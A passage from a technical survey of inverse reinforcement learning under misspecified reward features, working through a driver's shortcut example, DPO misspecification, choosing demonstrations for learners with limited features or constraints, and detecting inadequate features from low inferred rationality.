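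For the shortcut learner, J = 2(0.9(1 − p₁)² + 0.1p₁₀²). A large positive weight brings both probabilities close to 1 and J close to its lower limit of 0.2. The best policy by this measure therefore takes every shortcut, including the one past the school, because it agrees with the driver on 90% of trips. But a learner that starts from u = 0 won't reach this policy, because J falls slightly as u becomes negative. The search stops at a local minimum at about u = −0.017 (with β = 1), where the probability of taking each shortcut is again close to one half.

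In both cases J stays well above zero no matter how many trips the learner observes, which is a sign of a problem. A feature-matching learner reduces its gap to zero, so there is no such sign.

### Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward. For every observed action, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a demonstrator with that reward would have taken the action, usually given by the Boltzmann rule. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. The learner can then plan with the average reward under the posterior, which maximises expected return because return is linear in the reward.

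Suppose the shortcut learner allows only two values of u, 1 (the driver likes saving time) and −1 (the driver dislikes it), with equal prior probability, and uses β = 1. Its data are 100 trips, 10 of them past the school.

- Each one-minute shortcut that the driver takes multiplies the odds in favour of u = 1 by e, about 2.7. Ninety of them contribute e⁹⁰.
- Each ten-minute shortcut that the driver refuses multiplies the odds in favour of u = −1 by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Ten of them contribute e¹⁰⁰.

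The learner favours the hypothesis that the driver dislikes saving time (u = −1) by 22,000 to 1, and it plans never to take a shortcut. Another 100 trips like these would square those odds. Yet u = −1 fits the data poorly, giving the driver's actual choice on one-minute trips a probability of only 27%. Adding u = 0 to the list would reveal this, because it treats every choice as a coin toss and still fits far better than either candidate.

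The same thing happens in general. After n observations, the log of the odds between candidates R₁ and R₂ is the log of their prior odds plus n times the average of

log P(a|s, R₁) − log P(a|s, R₂).

Unless this average tends to zero, the odds grow or shrink exponentially with n. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the highest average log probability, even if every candidate is wrong. A candidate's high posterior probability means only that the other candidates fit worse.

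Steinhardt and Evans demonstrate misplaced confidence of this kind in an essay on misspecified models. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident that she does not care about the task. When she does the work, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The error in this example is in the model of how Alice chooses, not in the features, but the learner's calculation is the same.

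Their essay also explains why accurate predictions don't show that a learner has inferred the right reward. In its example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly, while a learner that infers the right goal but gets some details slightly wrong may predict fewer.

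A related problem affects language models trained on people's preferences between responses rather than on demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that preferred responses become more likely, without fitting a separate reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that this is equivalent to finding the reward closest to the true one among those the model's possible policies can express, where closeness depends on how often the data compare each pair of responses. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that makes the response worth 2 more likely as it makes the best response less likely. If most comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, training makes the best response less likely and lowers the average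 reward, but if most are between the responses worth 2 and 3, training works as intended. Even unlimited data does not help, because the error comes from the mix of comparisons and the limits on what the model can express.

### Copying actions

A learner can also copy the driver's choice on each kind of trip without inferring a reward. This works perfectly in the shortcut example, because a rule for choosing actions can treat the two kinds of trip differently even though no reward built from the learner's features can.

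| Learner | Takes one-minute shortcut | Takes school shortcut | True return per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, starting with no shortcuts | 47% | 47% | −0.52 |
| Projection, starting with the school shortcut only | 0% | 90% | −1.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 50% | 45% | −0.46 |
| Policy matching, lowest loss | 100% | 100% | −1.1 |
| Bayesian, with u = 1 or −1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Copying | 100% | 0% | 0.9 |

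The ranking of the learners that infer a reward depends on the size of the penalty for passing the school, which nobody can determine from the demonstrations. If the penalty were 11 instead of 30, the driver would behave the same way, but the policy-matching learner would earn 0.8 per trip, more than any other learner that infers a reward.

But a learner that only copies the driver has no route for a trip the driver never made, and no reward to optimise if the roads change. A policy-matching learner is a compromise, since it tries to match the demonstrated actions but uses a reward to decide what to do elsewhere.

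### Early tests with altered features

Neu and Szepesvári tested this compromise on grids of 100 cells, where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The true reward was a weighted sum of five essentially random features. The learner learned from ten 100-step trajectories of an optimal policy, except in experiments that varied the amount of data.

They ran the learners with the original features and with two altered sets. For the transformed set, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features. For the perturbed set, they added random noise to each feature, up to half its maximum value, so in general no weighted sum of the new features equals the true reward. The table gives the average error in the learned policy, measured as the squared difference in action probabilities and weighted by how often the expert visits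 each state.

| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient with adaptive steps | Plain gradient | Max margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

With perturbed features, the natural-gradient learner's error was about a fifteenth of the max-margin learner's, even though Neu and Szepesvári gave the max-margin learner an advantage by reporting the best policy it found in 100 rounds. The max-margin results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

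The difference depended heavily on how the learner searches for weights, not just on the loss it minimises. The plain-gradient learner minimises the same loss as the natural-gradient learner, but its error with perturbed features was eight times as large.

These are early, small-scale results, and the measure favours policy matching because it is what policy matching minimises. Abbeel and Ng designed their method to match the expert's return, but the reported results don't include that return. A policy that differs from the expert's in many states can lose much less return than one that differs in a single state. Random noise is also a milder error than a missing feature, such as the school.

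### A continuous test of wrong reward features

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of wrong features in a simulated building with eight zones. A leader agent sets the insulation and airflow, and a follower agent runs the heating and cooling according to a reward that the leader does not know. The leader estimates this reward from the follower's behaviour by a maximum-entropy method, then uses the estimate to predict how the follower will react to changes in the building. It repeats both steps after each change.

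The follower's reward penalises squared temperature deviations in each zone, with weights from 0.1 to 30, and the squared effort of heating and cooling. Kusaka and colleagues altered the features in three ways. They added products of temperatures in different zones to the true reward but not to the leader's features, froze some of the leader's weights, and gave the leader redundant features whose true weight was zero. The scores are the leader's return, where less negative is better.

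| Leader's model of the follower's reward | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| Products of temperatures missing | −128.4 ± 1.7 to −129.5 ± 2.3 |
| Three weights frozen at wrong values | −129.9 ± 1.9 |
| Two redundant features | −131.8 ± 1.6 |
| Five redundant features | −130.9 ± 1.0 |
| Three largest weights frozen at their true values | −141.4 ± 2.5 |
| No allowance for the follower's reaction | −153.2 |

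In the oddest result, freezing three weights at 1, 1 and 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8 caused almost no loss. Freezing the three largest weights, which made up about 80% of the total weight on temperature, caused a loss of about 12 points even though they were frozen at exactly the right values. Kusaka and colleagues attribute that loss to the restriction on which weights the leader could still adjust.

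The wrong weights were harmless because they concerned features that the follower's choices barely affected. Let μ(s, b) be the feature expectations after the follower takes action b in state s. An error Δ in the weights changes the comparison between actions b and b′ by

Δ·(μ(s, b) − μ(s, b′)).

If this is close to zero for all the actions the follower is likely to take, the wrong weights predict nearly the same behaviour as the right ones. Kusaka and colleagues measure how much μ(s, b) varies across the follower's actions and discard directions in which it hardly varies. Their three wrong weights lay mostly in those directions, so the method had already suppressed them. The shortcut example has no such protection, because the missing feature distinguishes taking the school shortcut from refusing it.

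The building scores are weaker evidence of an accurate inferred reward than they seem. When the true reward included products of temperatures, a leader that knew it exactly scored between −171.4 and −155.8, well below the score of the leader that had to infer it. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the exact reward made the leader's optimisation unstable, while discarding weak directions smoothed it. A good score can therefore come from easier optimisation instead of a better estimate. The test was also small, with either three or five runs per altered condition (the paper gives both numbers).

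## Choosing what to demonstrate

A teacher who knows how a learner infers rewards can choose demonstrations to suit the learner. If the learner's features can express the true reward, the teacher should demonstrate the optimal policy and only has to decide which parts of it to show. If they can't, the teacher may do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy.

### Covering the inequalities

Each optimal action the learner observes puts inequalities on the weights, and the weights that satisfy all of them form the consistent reward set. Different demonstrations often reveal the same inequality, and many inequalities follow from others. Brown and Niekum therefore treat choosing demonstrations as a set-cover problem, which aims to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. The items are the inequalities that define the cone of consistent weights, and each set contains the inequalities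 revealed by one trajectory. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward, and the feature expectations μ(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then following that policy.
2. Write down w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s, optimal action a and alternative b. Scale each difference to length 1 and delete duplicates.
3. Delete every inequality that follows from the others. To test an inequality, remove it and use a linear program to check whether the rest still enforce it.
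4. From each possible starting state, generate a trajectory that follows the optimal policy, and note which of the remaining inequalities it reveals.
5. Pick the trajectory that reveals the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none are left.

The algorithm solves one planning problem, in step 1, and never has to run the learner. In the six-cell grid from the section on perfect features, two inequalities remain after step 3. The trajectory from the top right cell reveals both, so the algorithm returns only that trajectory.

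*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced an older method that measures how much uncertainty the demonstrations leave. It draws random weight vectors from a cube and computes the fraction that satisfy every inequality revealed so far. It then adds whichever trajectory lowers this fraction most, and stops when it falls below a chosen threshold.

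Brown and Niekum object that a small volume of remaining weights does not ensure a small loss of return, so someone would have to tune the threshold for every task. Random sampling also estimates volumes badly when there are many features. Ties can also make the method stop too early. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner gets two opposite inequalities, which together force an equality. The remaining weights then lie on a flat surface with zero volume, so the method stops. In one of their examples, it stops without showing what to do from one of the starting cells.

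They compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids, with eight features and γ = 0.95. Each demonstration was a single state and the action taken there. To remove the need for a threshold, they ran the volume method until no new demonstration reduced its estimate.

| Method | Demonstrated pairs | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
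| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Set cover without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

Set cover was about 10,000 times as fast as the largest volume run and led to almost no loss. But it also gave twice as many demonstrations, and the last row suggests that the number mattered a great deal. Nearly the same number of pairs, picked at random from the optimal policy, led to a loss of only 0.015. The volume method therefore failed mostly because it stopped too early. Careful selection helped the learner choose the right action in more states, but most of the mistakes it prevented would have caused little loss.

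### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

Brown and Niekum's algorithm greedily selects demonstrations until they reveal every inequality. The usual guarantee for this problem is that greedy selection needs at most 1 + ln n times the minimum number of demonstrations, where n is the largest number of inequalities that any one demonstration reveals. Brown and Niekum state a stronger guarantee, that their algorithm is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but this seems to come from a different problem, in which the teacher may give only k demonstrations. In that problem, greedy selection reveals at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the inequalities that the best k demonstrations would reveal.

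Suppose that 30 inequalities remain, and that one trajectory reveals 15 of them and another reveals the other 15, so two demonstrations are enough. If a third trajectory reveals 16, eight from each half, the greedy algorithm picks it first. That leaves seven in each half, and the algorithm may then pick trajectories that reveal eight, four and two of these 14. It would use four demonstrations, twice the minimum. This exceeds the claimed bound even on a generous reading, where the bound is 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum.

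The correction makes little difference in the grid experiment. With four possible moves, each state-action pair gives at most three inequalities. For sets of that size, the greedy algorithm chooses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, times as many pairs as the smallest cover.

The proof also covers only Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and policy-matching learners that treat the demonstrations as error-free. These learners keep only rewards that satisfy every inequality. A feature-matching learner does not use these inequalities, so the theorem does not apply to it.

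### The same inequalities in the learner's features

When the learner has only the features Aφ(s), where A is the worldview matrix, its rewards have weights u and its inequalities become

u·A(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

These are the original inequalities with w replaced by Aᵀu, so the learner's consistent weights are a slice through the original cone. If two actions lead to the same visible features, their inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and constrains nothing. Other inequalities that were necessary in the full cone may be redundant in the slice. A teacher who runs the algorithm on the true features can therefore select demonstrations that reveal nothing to this learner.

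If the linear-programming test from the earlier section gives a positive margin, the slice contains rewards that lead to the desired policy. The teacher can then run steps 2 to 5 on the learner's features, and the algorithm works as before. If only trivial rewards fit, covering every inequality is harmful, because each new demonstration removes rewards until only those that make all policies equal remain.

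The driver who takes one-minute shortcuts but refuses the ten-minute shortcut past a school illustrates this. Taking the one-minute shortcuts implies that u, the learner's weight on minutes saved, is at least 0, and refusing the school shortcut implies that it is at most 0. The set-cover algorithm demonstrates both kinds of trip, so the learner infers u = 0. Its true return is then −0.55 per trip if it takes each shortcut with probability 1/2, and −2 if it happens to take only the school shortcut.

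A teacher does better by demonstrating only the school trip, which is truthful but leaves out the harmless shortcut. The learner then infers that u ≤ 0. Brown and Niekum assume that a learner never chooses a constant reward when another one fits, so this learner picks a negative weight, takes no shortcuts and earns 0.

### The five-cell corridor

A teacher may have to show a feature-matching learner a policy that is not optimal. Haug and colleagues demonstrate this with the row of five cells from the section on testing. The rewards rise from left to right, and the learner sees only whether it is in the centre cell. Here the agent starts in each cell with equal probability.

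The optimal policy ends up alternating between the two right-hand cells, and its mirror image does the same on the left. When started from mirrored cells, the two policies visit the centre equally often, so a learner that matches what it sees may choose either. Haug and colleagues suggest demonstrating a policy that goes to the centre and then alternates between the third and fourth cells. A learner may again choose the mirror image, but this mistake loses less reward.

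The paper gives only the order of the returns, not their values. The table below shows the values calculated for γ = 0.9 and rewards of exactly −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and adds a third demonstration not in the paper. In that demonstration, the agent avoids the centre, and if it starts there, it leaves to the right and never comes back.

| Demonstration | Discounted visits to the centre | Teacher's return | Learner's worst return |
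|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Go to the centre, then alternate | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |
| Keep off the centre | 0.20 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

The optimal policy is the worst of the three demonstrations for this learner, which can end up with a return of −6.20, the lowest that any policy can get in this corridor. "Keep off the centre" is the safest. A learner that matches it and starts to the left or right of the centre has to stay on that side, because it can't cross without visiting the centre. The returns from the two sides cancel, leaving only the start in the centre, from which the learner may go the wrong way. That start is worth 6.63 in either direction and happens a fifth of the time, which gives 1.33.

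This ranking depends on an exact match. Suppose the learner tolerates an error of 0.1 in the discounted visits to the centre. If the demonstration is "keep off the centre", the tolerance lets the learner cross from the right side to the left in some cases, and its worst return falls to −2.75. If the demonstration is "go to the centre, then alternate", its worst return falls only to −2.19. By this calculation, going to the centre becomes the safer demonstration once the tolerance exceeds about 0.06.

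A maximum-entropy learner earns 0 in this corridor whatever the teacher demonstrates. The learner's features cannot distinguish a policy from its mirror image, and the two are equally random. Since only one policy is the most random among those that match the demonstration on these features, it must be its own mirror image, so the rewards on the two sides cancel. Zero is better than the −1.33 that the teacher can guarantee for a learner that breaks ties arbitrarily. To raise it further, the teacher would have to change something other than the demonstration, such as where the agent starts or which features the learner has.

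### The best demonstration lies at a corner

The corridor is an instance of a general rule, which follows from Haug and colleagues' definitions, though they do not state it. Let x = Aμ be the feature expectations that the learner sees, and let W(x) be the lowest true return among all policies that look like x:

W(x) = the minimum of w\*·μ over all attainable μ with Aμ = x.

A cautious teacher wants to demonstrate the x that makes W(x) as large as possible. Some corner of the set of possible x provably achieves this maximum.

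1. Take two demonstrations that look like x₁ and x₂, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the worst policies that match them.
2. A learner can follow the policy behind μ₁ with probability t and the policy behind μ₂ otherwise, choosing once at the start. This mixture looks like tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂, and its true return is tW(x₁) + (1 − t)W(x₂).
3. The worst policy that looks like tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂ can't be better than this mixture. Therefore W(tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂) ≤ tW(x₁) + (1 − t)W(x₂), which means that W is a convex function.
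4. With finitely many states and actions, the possible x form a polytope, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. By step 3, W at that point is at most the same weighted average of W at the corners, so at least one corner is as good or better.

In the corridor, x is a single number, so the polytope is the interval from 0.20 to 4.65. Its two corners correspond to visiting the centre as little and as much as possible. The optimal policy lies between them at 0.54, so the table already contains the best possible guarantee.

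Each corner is the unique optimum, as the learner sees it, for some reward the learner can express. A cautious teacher can therefore ignore the true optimum at first and consider only policies that are optimal for some representable reward. For each such reward, the teacher finds the policy that does worst under the true reward among those tied for best. It then demonstrates for the representable reward whose worst tied policy does best under the true reward. A deterministic policy is always enough. With one visible feature, the teacher has only two cases to check. But the number of corners can grow very quickly as features are added, and there is no efficient general method for maximising a convex function. A teacher with many features may therefore have to settle for a good corner instead of the best one.

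The rule also gives a substitute for each of two unteachable policies from earlier sections. In the triangle with w\* = (0.6, 0.8), a learner shown the best outcome, b, might choose the worthless outcome c. If the teacher demonstrates a instead, the learner can only choose a, which is worth 0.6, compared with 0.8 for b. For the shortcut driver, the visible feature ranges from 0 to 1.9 minutes saved per trip. The true return is −1.1 for taking every shortcut and 0 for taking none, so the driver should refuse them all, including the harmless ones. Demonstrating the optimal policy could lead a feature-matching learner to a return of −1.8.

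The cautious choice may give up reward, because a learner shown the driver's real policy might have matched it perfectly and earned 0.9. A teacher who knows how the learner breaks ties should use that knowledge and need not choose a corner.

### Learners with constraints of their own

A learner can have all the relevant features and still be unable or unwilling to do what the teacher demonstrates. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that prefers motorways for safety while the teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route.

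In the basic model, the learner accepts only policies that satisfy its constraints. Let C be the set of feature expectations that these policies can produce, in the features of the true reward. If the demonstration's feature expectations lie in C, the learner matches them. Otherwise it chooses the closest point in C, which can score poorly under the true reward. In one example, stars are worth 1.0 and plus signs 0.9, but the learner avoids areas near the stars. If the teacher demonstrates a policy that collects stars, the learner ends up collecting very little. Demonstrating one that collects plus signs would have given the learner a good policy it could imitate.

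A teacher who knows the constraints should therefore solve

maximise w\*·μ(π) over all policies π with μ(π) in C,

and demonstrate the result. This is a linear program if the constraints are linear. The gain over a teacher who demonstrates the unconstrained optimum π\* is

max over μ in C of w\*·μ − w\*·(the point in C closest to μ(π\*)),

which can't be negative because the closest point is itself in C.

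Tschiatschek and colleagues also consider a learner that is penalised separately for breaking its constraints and for failing to match the demonstration. To choose a demonstration, the teacher has to predict the result of the learner's own optimisation. The researchers replace the learner's problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy, which turns the two nested problems into one. That problem can have several local optima, so they try two starting points and keep the better result.

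They tested this teacher on random 10 by 10 grids with two stars (reward 1.0), two plus signs (0.9) and two dots (0.2). Green markers lay on or next to the stars, and yellow markers lay one or two cells from the plus signs. The five learners avoided progressively larger areas around these markers. The table gives each learner's average reward over ten grids.

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores constraints | Teacher allows for them |
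|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green markers, up to 1 cell away | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Green up to 2 cells, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Green up to 2 cells, yellow up to 1 cell | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Green and yellow up to 2 cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The teacher who ignores the constraints keeps demonstrating stars, so the constrained learners get no useful information about the other objects. The second learner earns almost no reward, although it could have earned 90% of the unconstrained reward from plus signs.

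When the teacher does not know the constraints, it can infer them from the learner's responses. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both for the learner that chooses the closest point in C.

In the volume-search method, the teacher keeps a set known to contain C and demonstrates the best policy in it. If the learner responds with something else, the teacher cuts away part of the set and tries again. This works because C is convex, so if the learner's response is the point in C closest to the demonstration, all of C lies on one side of a plane through it. When the learner matches a demonstration to within ε, its return is within ε of the best that its constraints allow.

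In the line-search method, the teacher starts from the learner's current feature expectations and looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie further along the direction of the true weights w\*. The teacher then demonstrates that policy, which moves the learner towards higher reward. If the teacher can always find a policy at least some minimum distance further along, the learner improves in every round until it is close to its best possible return.

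| Teacher | Reward on 10 by 10 grids |
|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 7.62 |
| Ignores the constraints | 3.94 |
| Assumes the strictest constraints | 1.68 |
| Volume search, third round | 7.50 |
| Volume search, end | 6.85 |
| Line search, third round | 6.14 |
| Line search, end | 7.64 |

These results are for a learner that avoids only the areas near stars, with a limit that allows occasional visits. Within a few rounds, both adaptive teachers came close to the teacher with full knowledge. Volume search then got slightly worse, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to the simulated learner computing its closest point only approximately. The third row shows that a teacher can be too cautious, since assuming constraints the learner did not have hurt performance more than ignoring the ones it did have.

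The adaptive methods need a learner that responds predictably and a teacher that can observe the feature expectations of the learner's policy. The learner in the corridor is unpredictable because it might go right after one demonstration and left after the next. By watching it, the teacher would see the mistake but not how to correct it.

### Demonstrations that give up reward to convey information

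Even when the learner has every feature, optimal behaviour may not be the best demonstration, because it shows what the teacher likes most but little about their other preferences. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. In the version that resembles apprenticeship learning, the human acts first while the robot watches, and the robot then acts alone. The robot does best by planning with the average reward under its beliefs. The human has to weigh the reward from the demonstration against the demonstration's effect on those beliefs.

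In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who considers only the immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

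Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. By symmetry, it beats making two paperclips when θ < 51/92. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas the expert does so only at 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same range, and use the example to prove that when a robot expects expert behaviour, the human's best response can be to act differently.

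Larger problems need an approximation. Let φ(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and φ_θ the totals that the robot would expect from a demonstrator with the true weights θ. The human picks the trajectory that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where η sets how much reward to give up for a more typical set of features. On a grid with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other. The instructive trajectory visits both.

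In simulations with 500 random reward vectors and a maximum-entropy robot, instructive demonstrations helped the robot infer the reward more accurately and lose less return than expert demonstrations did, with either 3 or 10 features. The benefit was greatest when the robot expected moderate noise in the demonstrations. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't tell apart the many rewards that share an optimal trajectory. The robot always had the right features, so the results do not show how well the formula works when some features are missing.

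A learner can also allow for the fact that its teacher chooses examples deliberately. Brown and Niekum built a Bayesian learner that favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and informative. For each candidate reward, it uses the set-cover algorithm to find the best lesson, then lowers the candidate's probability if the actual demonstrations are much more or less informative than that lesson. On a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than the ordinary Bayesian learner. But its conclusions depend on why the teacher chose the examples. If a teacher leaves out the one-minute shortcut because the features are inadequate, the learner may draw false conclusions from the omission.

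### Human learners

A robot can also demonstrate its behaviour to people so that they can predict it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the set-cover method compares demonstrations with the wrong alternatives. Its inequalities compare the optimal trajectory with one where the robot makes a single wrong move and then behaves optimally again, but people are more likely to imagine a robot that consistently pursues a slightly different goal.

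Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. Someone who sees this may conclude that the robot always avoids mud, and expect it to do so even when the detour takes four extra steps. But the robot's reward penalizes mud only three times as much as a step, so it drives straight through. Showing the person this second trip corrects the false impression by putting an upper limit on the mud penalty. Comparing the robot's path only with single wrong moves would leave out the complete detour that the person expected.

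The method that Lee and colleagues propose keeps a model of the weights that the person might still believe in.

1. Sample weights from this model.
2. For each possible demonstration, compute what a robot with each of the sampled weights would have done instead.
3. Choose the demonstration whose differences from these expectations rule out the most remaining weights.
4. Remove the excluded weights from the model and go back to step 1.

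They tested this with 216 people online, who learned about three simulated tasks from five to seven demonstrations each. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. They then predicted the robot's best route in new situations, which the researchers had sorted by difficulty. A situation counted as difficult if few of the weights a participant might believe in led to the right route. This measure predicted performance well. Participants found the best route in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of difficult ones.

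The new way of choosing demonstrations raised the share of correct answers on difficult tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, and it made no significant difference overall. Participants also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. They also tried introducing the features gradually, which had no clear effect, perhaps because each task had only three features.

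In each task, every group's demonstrations left the same range of possible weights, so a learner that applied all the inequalities perfectly would have done equally well in each group. People's performance differed between groups, so a teacher of human learners also has to consider how hard each demonstration is to interpret.

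## Recognising that the features are inadequate

A teacher who knows the true reward can calculate what the learner's features miss. The learner, or an observer who sees only the behaviour, can't do this and can only check how well the best reward the learner can express predicts the demonstrator's actions. A poor fit shows that something is wrong, though not necessarily with the features. Depending on how many weights the learner could adjust, a good fit may not be evidence that the features are adequate.

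### Counting weights

A policy over S states and A actions has S(A − 1) free parameters. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the learner's reward has d weights, varying the weights produces a set of policies with at most d dimensions. When d is smaller than S(A − 1), this set is like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, and a policy chosen at random almost never lies on it. Inadequate features therefore usually produce a visible misfit.

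The misfit disappears when there are at least S(A − 1) weights and they have independent effects on behaviour. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. This many weights can always express such a reward, whatever the demonstrator cares about.

Suppose a driver takes a shortcut that saves one minute on 60 of 80 trips, and a shortcut past a school that saves ten minutes on 4 of 20 trips. The policy has two free parameters, the log-odds of taking each shortcut, which are log 3 = 1.10 and log ¼ = −1.39. A learner whose only feature is minutes saved, with weight u, predicts log-odds of u and 10u. The first requires u = 1.10 and the second requires u = −0.14, so no weight fits both.

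Now give the learner a second feature. Suppose that the road past the school is also cobbled.

| Learner's features | Best weights | Predicted use of one-minute shortcut | Predicted use of school shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −0.08 | 48% | 31% |
| Minutes, school | 1.10, −12.4 | 75% | 20% |
| Minutes, cobbles | 1.10, −12.4 | 75% | 20% |

A standard test confirms that the first learner's misfit is not due to chance. Twice the difference in log probability between the learner's best fit and the observed frequencies is 25.5. If one weight were enough, this number would exceed 3.8 in only about 5% of samples. The number grows with the number of trips, so a handful of trips would not have exposed the problem.

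The second and third learners fit perfectly, because two weights can match any two log-odds. If the driver is avoiding the school, the third learner has the wrong feature, but these 100 trips can't reveal the error. Observing whether the driver also avoids a cobbled road without a school would reveal it.

A feature-matching learner adjusts k weights to match k feature expectations, so no expectations are left over to show that the features are inadequate. A better test is to compare the learned policy's action probabilities with the demonstrator's in each state.

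Even a reward with few weights can fit well by coincidence. In the two-state example with the closed road, the state-based reward had only one weight that affected behaviour, yet it matched both of the policy's free parameters.

### How rational the person appears

In the shortcut example, the misfit also affects the size of the weights. If we rescale the weight vector to length 1, its original length becomes a separate factor, β, which measures how consistently the driver seems to pursue the reward. The learner whose only feature is minutes infers β = 0.08, which describes a driver who chooses almost at random. The other two learners infer β = 12.4.

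Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat a low β as a sign that the robot's features may be inadequate. Their robot considers 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally likely at first. After each demonstration, it updates the probability of every combination by comparing the demonstration with 1,500 alternative trajectories. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector, the robot gives a warning.

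In a test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the speed of the motion, the distance to the table and the closeness to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Robot has the feature | Robot's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
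| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" after some demonstrations, lowest β after others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear after one demonstration, right after all 12 |

The third row shows the same problem as the cobbled road example. From that starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence fell, because the other paths ignored the laptop.

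The last row shows the opposite error. The robot's feature summed the distance to the table along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once. People lowered the cup gradually, and the robot treated this as noise even though it had the right feature.

The value of β has no universal meaning, because it depends on the units of the features. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also uses a threshold on the robot's confidence to detect a missing feature.

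### Learning less from unexplained corrections

The method began with physical corrections instead of full demonstrations. In work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a person pushes the arm while it carries out a task. The robot calculates how the push u changes its features, then finds the smallest push u\* that would have changed them by the same amount. Its estimate of β is

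β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Take k = 7 and a push with ‖u‖² = 25. If the person pushes almost straight towards the table, ‖u\*‖² might be 24, which gives β = 3.5. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to sink a little, ‖u\*‖² might be 4, which gives β = 0.17. The sideways push would be a wasteful way to lower the arm, so the person probably wanted something else.

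The robot then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − αp(Φ_new − Φ_old),

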